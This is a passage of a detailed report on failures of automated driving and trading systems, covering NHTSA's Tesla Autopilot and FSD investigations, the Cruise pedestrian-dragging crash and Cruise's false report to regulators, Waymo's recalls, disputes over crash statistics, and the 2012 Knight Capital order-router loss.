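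Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They studied the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using onboard video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, but had video and logs for some. They then sorted all 956 into groups.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
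|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | – |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | – |
| *Subtotal: crashes relevant to the investigation* | *467* | *13* |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| The data were insufficient | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully in use, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
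| The driver was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | – |

Tesla's software could still have been at fault in some of the 489 crashes that NHTSA set aside. Investigators could not tell what had happened in 131 of them, and 75 involved Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system.

The frontal crashes provide the best evidence about drivers' attention. For 109 of them, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. It was visible for between two and five seconds in another 42, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 crashes for which investigators could determine the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before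 impact.

Many of these drivers would have had time to avoid the collision if they had been looking. NHTSA also found that they were meeting Tesla's criteria for driver engagement when they crashed. Investigators already knew which object in the video was the hazard when they estimated how long it was visible, but that hindsight matters little when the hazard was in view for ten seconds.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a truck turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

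The unintended switch-offs, by contrast, happened when a driver turned the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. Engineers call this kind of mistake about which functions are active "mode confusion". NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override.

### The "critical safety gap"

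NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. Drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do. NHTSA said this "critical safety gap" led to misuse that Tesla could have foreseen and crashes that drivers could have avoided. Such misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design as well as the drivers, partly because of how it compared with other manufacturers' systems. If a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted, and a harder turn switched Autosteer off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-centring automatically. Tesla drivers who made small corrections therefore had to keep reactivating Autosteer, which discouraged the involvement that Tesla asked for. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting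 that the driver is not in control. Competitors used words such as "assist" and "team".

NHTSA compared Tesla's design with those of other carmakers and called Tesla an outlier in the industry. This weakens the argument that inattentive drivers alone were to blame, since inattentive people drive other makes too. But NHTSA did not show that drivers of comparable cars paid more attention on comparable roads.

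### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent out a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a workshop. According to Electrek (2024), a news site about electric vehicles, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings.

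The update made the warnings larger and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight in the Model 3 and Model Y, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention lost the use of Autopilot for a week. The update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, according to Tesla's recall description, quoted by the news site Teslarati. Drivers could still use Autosteer on other roads, so Tesla had not adopted the restriction the NTSB recommended after Williston.

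NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes of the kinds the recall was supposed to address. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released separate updates for problems that appeared related to the investigation, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

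NHTSA's early tests are better evidence of whether the update worked than the twenty crashes, which could have happened even if the update reduced the crash rate. PropertyCasualty360 reports that NHTSA's testers could find no difference between updated and unmodified cars in when the warnings began. If the warnings came no sooner, making them larger would not have helped a driver like the man at Delray Beach, who crashed before the first warning was due.

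NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its query about whether the new software keeps drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 per cent of those recalled, had received the software by January 2026, but this figure does not measure its effect on drivers' attention.

### Full Self-Driving in fog and at red lights

Full Self-Driving (FSD) extends automated driving to city streets, including turns and traffic lights. Despite the name, it is also a Level 2 system, and Tesla now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA has been investigating two kinds of failure in FSD.

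In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla added software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this safeguard may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until just before impact. FSD also lost track of vehicles ahead or never detected them.

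NHTSA opened this investigation in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, a step that can lead to a recall. Tesla began developing an improvement to the visibility software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to Tesla, the new software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's description of Tesla's analysis is more cautious, saying that the update "may have affected" three of them.

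The investigation was still active in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded about removing radar.

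The second investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in all. Some cars drove through red lights, in a few cases after stopping completely. Others crossed into oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Many of the incidents come from unverified owner complaints, although manufacturers' crash reports support some of them. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a common-cause failure. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

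Driver attention is a weaker safeguard against this kind of failure. With Autopilot, a driver who was watching the road could often have seen the obstacle for at least five seconds. When FSD pulls away from a red light or swerves into an oncoming lane, even a careful driver has very little time to react, so NHTSA is examining whether its manoeuvres can be too sudden to supervise. The Associated Press still listed this investigation as open in March 2026.

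Not all of NHTSA's investigations of Tesla have led to a recall. In April 2026 the agency closed its investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, as CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports. The incidents had mostly caused minor damage at low speed, with no reported injuries, and Tesla had issued software fixes.

Tesla has begun to remove the option of human intervention. On 3 September 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial use in Austin, Texas, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals.

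### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered how far Tesla was responsible for a driver's misuse of Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, less than two months after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage.

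In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It blames the crash on McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect in the car caused it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

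Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Recklessness and a defective design can both contribute to a crash, and the jury divided responsibility accordingly. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported Tesla's latest arguments.

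### The dispute over Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla defends its systems with its own crash rates, usually published as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed. In recent years it has reported several times as many miles per crash with Autopilot as without it.

The main objection to this comparison is that drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and drive themselves in towns. As an invented example, suppose that cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles in towns, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of other miles are on highways, cars on Autopilot will crash once every 3.6 million miles and the others once every 1.3 million, so Autopilot will look almost three times as safe even though it makes no difference on either kind of road.

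Tesla owners are also not a random sample of American drivers, and their cars are newer than average, so a comparison with all traffic may reflect the owners or the cars as much as the software. Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes part of this problem, but drivers still choose when to use Autopilot, and sensible drivers avoid it in heavy rain.

NHTSA also objected to the way Tesla counts crashes. The company largely receives data only on crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deployed in 18 per cent of the crashes that police recorded in 2021. Police-reported crashes are therefore more than five times as numerous as those in which airbags deployed, so comparing Tesla's count with the police total is misleading. Tesla can miss even severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's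 system had not reported to the company.

None of this shows that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. NHTSA could not give a reliable crash rate, and it based its case on how the crashes happened rather than on a simple comparison of crash reports between manufacturers. Such a comparison could make Tesla's record look worse than its rivals', because Tesla receives automatic reports while most rivals learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Autopilot may prevent some collisions that people would have caused and still contribute to others that an attentive driver would have avoided.

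Settling the question would take crash and mileage figures for the same kinds of road, with and without the software. The NTSB identified data on automated driving, including exposure data, as a safety issue in its 2017 Williston report. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, but not for a breakdown of that mileage by type of road.

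## Driverless taxis: Cruise and Waymo, 2023–2026

Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both relied on a person to step in when the software failed. Driverless taxis have no such person, so the software has to handle everything on the road, including the seconds after a crash. Two companies have run large driverless taxi services in the United States. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped running its service after a crash in San Francisco that seriously injured a pedestrian. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles, and its cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do. But the cars have repeated some dangerous mistakes after Waymo updated the software to prevent them.

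### Two impacts in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a "Do Not Walk" signal. On the other side of the junction, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just pulled away from the lights in neighbouring lanes. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

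Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The table below condenses that timeline.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car's impact | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) | Event |
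|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | – | The software predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not treat this as a possible collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | – | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
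| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders steering and braking |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops on top of her |
| 1.83 | – | The car moves off and begins to drag her |
| 5.8 | – | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she ended up back in the lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

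Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". But according to Koopman's account of Exponent's analysis, the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane, although a human driver could not have reacted that fast. The software took about half a second to command braking, which is slow for a system whose makers cite reaction time as one of its advantages over people. As in Tempe, the software had detected the pedestrian well in advance and then lost track of her.

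### Why the car moved again

After a collision, a Cruise car either stayed where it was or pulled over, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

To determine what the car had hit, the software relied on its tracking from the last moments before impact, when the car's body hid much of her from its lidar. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. One of the cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The software stopped the car because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

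Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another. Stranded Cruise cars had also repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over as designed, but it did so based on an incorrect assessment of what had just happened.

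Cruise's contractors in Arizona could have corrected that account. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving and did not need their permission. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

### What Cruise told its regulators

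According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, an engineer posted an internal message at 3:45 a.m. saying that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed federal, state and city officials later that day.

Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody at Cruise described the dragging aloud. San Francisco police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. Journalists saw only a shorter clip, because executives were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first.

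Cruise had to give NHTSA a written account of the events before, during and after the crash. It left out the dragging both in its report the next day and in a follow-up ten days after the crash, although NHTSA received a copy of the full video on the first day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of withholding information about the car's second movement.

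Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees had set out to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years, subject to conditions. Outsiders get much of what they know about driverless crashes from reports like the one Cruise falsified.

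### The recall and the end of the service

Cruise stopped operating all its driverless cars on 26 October 2023 and recalled the software on 950 of them on 7 November. In its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (NHTSA, 2023), the company estimated that all 950 had the defect. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so cars had been driving with the fault for up to two years before these circumstances exposed it. Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have stayed where it was.

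Cruise counted the crash as the first in more than five million miles in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. NHTSA later found five collisions with pedestrians in the company's records, three of them with injuries. The agency's closing summary, *Investigation* PE23018 (2025), does not include the date of each collision or whether an operator was on board.

NHTSA had opened that investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general, but the recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 without a finding on the wider question, because Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was in use on public roads. By then the chief executive and ten other employees had left, and the company had cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

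### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Investigation* PE25013 (2025), says similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

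According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six more cases in Atlanta since May. None of these incidents injured anyone.

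The cars generally detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but then set off too soon. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses, and this rule overrode the one that protected the bus's passengers. According to Waymo's recall filing, quoted by the website CarComplaints in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road.

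Waymo traced the fault to software released from 20 August 2025 onwards. If the first Atlanta case did happen in May, that software cannot have been the whole cause. The company finished installing an update on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, but he gave no figures (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

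Austin's school district had reported 20 violations by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses, and said the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The NTSB is examining a 12 January 2026 incident in Austin and similar ones.

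On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

The update did not remove the fault, and neither statement settles whether it helped. The recalled software was in use for about three months before the update, whereas NHTSA had almost a year of driving to examine afterwards, with more miles each week and more people watching for violations. The number of incidents could therefore be higher after the update even if the rate per encounter fell. But a citation depends on someone recording the violation and pursuing it, and the months since March include the summer holidays,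 when there are far fewer school buses to pass.

### Into the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, at about 40 mph. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles running two generations of its software, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). As with the buses, the main problem was how the cars responded. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes cars on faster roads that detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down, but do not stop.

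Waymo did not yet have a permanent repair, so in the meantime it restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April, the day of the San Antonio incident. About a month later, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then suspended its service in six cities, including Dallas, Houston and Austin. The restrictions and map updates worked only if someone knew where and when water would collect, and they did not change how a car responded to an unexpected flood.

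### One program in every car

In most recalls, only some of the vehicles have the defect, such as a bad weld or a bolt from a faulty batch. The share was 100 per cent in Cruise's filing and in an earlier Waymo filing on 1,212 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, which is known as a common-cause failure.

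In the clearest example, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, but each of them judges the situation separately. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

A repair spreads just as widely, because a taxi company owns its cars and can update all of them within days without waiting for anyone to visit a garage or accept a download. A successful update improves the whole fleet at once, whereas no other driver improves when one person learns to stop for school buses.

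The freeway faults show how such a repair can fail. Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in May 2026, after its cars entered construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and described more than a dozen incursions, and in July it resumed freeway rides (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026; Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). After the November incidents, California's DMV banned the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", noting that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo proves it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

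Engineers can test an update against the incidents they know about, but roadworks differ from one site to the next, and an update that works for a dozen recorded incursions may not work for the next one. Rare faults are harder to test. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to establish when its cars might drag someone again. Rules also conflict, since a car that waits longer for a bus, or after a collision, will block traffic more often. NHTSA has not yet determined why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, so it is unclear which of these problems, if any, explains that failure. When an update is inadequate, the company still installs it on every car and says that it has solved the problem.

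### The comparison with human drivers

None of this shows that a human driver would have been safer over the same miles. Waymo's record is easier to compare with human driving than Tesla's is, because Waymo's software drives the whole trip instead of only the easy stretches where a driver switches it on. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a separate analysis of the crash reports that American companies must file, summarises the results. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer.

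Earlier studies used fewer miles but show the size of the difference more clearly. One compared Waymo's crashes with human crash rates, after correcting for vehicle type, road type and minor crashes that people never report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes another, which used insurance claims.

| Miles | Human benchmark | Outcome | Reduction for Waymo |
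|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Corrected crash rates | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Corrected crash rates | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | Property damage claims | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newest cars | Property damage claims | 86% |
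| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newest cars | Bodily injury claims | 90% |

The newest cars have automatic braking and other aids that older cars lack. Waymo still did far better than these cars, so modern equipment alone does not explain its advantage.

Waymo's own researchers led the crash-rate studies, and some of them also worked on the insurance research, so they have an obvious interest in the result. But the crash reports are public, and people outside the company initiate insurance claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check because it examines the mix of crash types across all the companies without using their mileage. The mix is consistent with Waymo's results, although it cannot show how often the cars crash.

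Judging a single crash also requires a benchmark. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit and slightly injured the child. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. Many human drivers would have hit the child too, perhaps at higher speed, but one crash is not enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

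Crash rates leave out much of what has gone wrong. They don't include cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone, or that block an ambulance, as a Waymo car did in Austin after a shooting in March 2026. In June, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called them largely isolated. The San Francisco dragging would count in these rates as a single injury crash started by a human driver.

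### More crashes, fewer per mile

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The article also reports that the cars' crash rate per million miles has been falling. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the cars there must have driven more than three times as far as in 2024.

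Waymo's national mileage grew so quickly that its weekly crashes could have risen even if its crash rate fell. NHTSA put the company's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. Waymo's total then rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of December to 200 million in February 2026, or about 3.5 million miles a week or more. At that mileage, a fall of a quarter in the crash rate would still have left about 30 per cent more crashes each week than in October. The rate would have had to fall by more than 40 per cent to keep the weekly number steady.

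Miles are a poor measure of exposure for the school-bus fault, though, because a car can pass a stopped bus only when it meets one, and Waymo's published mileage does not show how often that happens. Driving more miles at night, when few school buses run, would lower the rate of violations per mile without making children any safer.

Deaths are too rare for the published comparisons to show whether driverless taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. Since 2014, about 1.1 to 1.4 people have died on American roads per 100 million miles driven, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, 56.7 million miles would bring 0.6 to 0.8 deaths, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about an even chance of causing none. Over 200 million miles, the expected number is 2.2 to 2.8, and the chance of no deaths is still 6 to 11 per cent. These probabilities assume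 that fatal crashes happen independently, which may not be true if the cars share a software fault.

The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes fast rural roads. An urban benchmark would probably be lower, so Waymo would need even more miles to show that it does better. The company claims 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, which suggests that deaths should fall too, but it has driven most of its miles on city streets. Crashes happen at much higher speeds on freeways, and Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways only a year before the state banned its cars from them.

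## Knight Capital's order router, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, repeated a mistake more than a thousand times a second for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The program followed fixed rules that people had written and learned nothing from data, so the case is no evidence about faults that come from training. It does show that a small error can do great damage when software repeats it quickly and nothing stops it automatically.

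*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of the fault. It is the order that settled the case against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

### The missing counter

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its main programs, SMARS, was a router that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and no single seller offered that many, the router split the "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to several places. It had to count the shares as it bought them and stop at 1,000.

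An old function in SMARS called Power Peg had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg but reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function the router ran. Setting the flag to "yes" would now start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code.

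From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

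Power Peg would not have run if Knight had deleted the old code, used a new flag or updated the eighth server, and it would have stopped when each order was full if Knight had left the counter in place. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure.

### Four million trades

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, for which SMARS sent millions of child orders. These led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is about 18,900 executions per customer order, and nearly 1,500 a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost Knight about $115, which few people at the firm would have noticed.

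The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, but Knight did not lose the money that evenly, because much of the loss depended on the prices at which it later closed its positions. When the orders stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy. The loss was about 7 per cent of these positions combined.

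Knight's own orders had helped move prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading during the fault, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) studied a fault at a high-frequency trading firm that closely matches Knight's. It found that prices moved by about 4 per cent in the stocks where the firm built up large positions, and took a day to recover. It also found that trading costs for institutions such as pension funds stayed higher for more than a week. Knight said that the erroneous orders had not harmed its own clients, but some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

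The rules on cancelling trades left Knight with nearly all of its trades. The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a securities industry magazine. Regulators had tightened these rules after the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs across the market reacted to one another. They had also introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin, quotes the SEC's head, Mary Schapiro, as saying that clear rules on which trades to cancel gave the market certainty. She credited both the rules and the circuit breakers with limiting the damage.

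Knight's share price fell by 75 per cent in two days, from $10.33 to $2.58, according to the Washington Examiner's *News Summary* (2012). Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012), and within a year it had merged with a competitor. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under a 2010 rule on how brokers must control their market access. The penalty was small compared with Knight's $460 million loss, so it can have added little to the firm's reasons for preventing another such failure.

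### The e-mails and the attempted repair

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Even a careful reader might not have seen the danger in a message that a function retired nine years earlier was disabled. But the message was odd for the first day of new code, and employees had almost an hour and a half to investigate it.

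Once trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account held trades from several sources, so the employees couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept sending orders to the market.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's technicians undid the latest change, which is often a sensible first response to a new fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made Power Peg available on those servers too, and more customer orders activated it. The error on one server had become a common-cause failure across all eight. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders, but Knight had no procedure specifying when to do so.

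### The limits that were missing

Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but these couldn't catch an error that started inside the router. The table below summarises the SEC's findings about the controls that might have limited the damage.

| Control | What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | None that was adequate | The router could send any number of child orders for one parent |
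| Limit on price | A cap of 9.5 per cent above or below the best market price | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 |
| Limit on the account where the trades collected | $2 million | No automatic control enforced it |
| Cap on the whole firm's exposure | None linked to the sending of orders | Trading continued whatever the total |
| Risk monitor | A screen showing positions after each trade | It gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
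| Incident procedure | None | Technicians had no instruction to disconnect the router |

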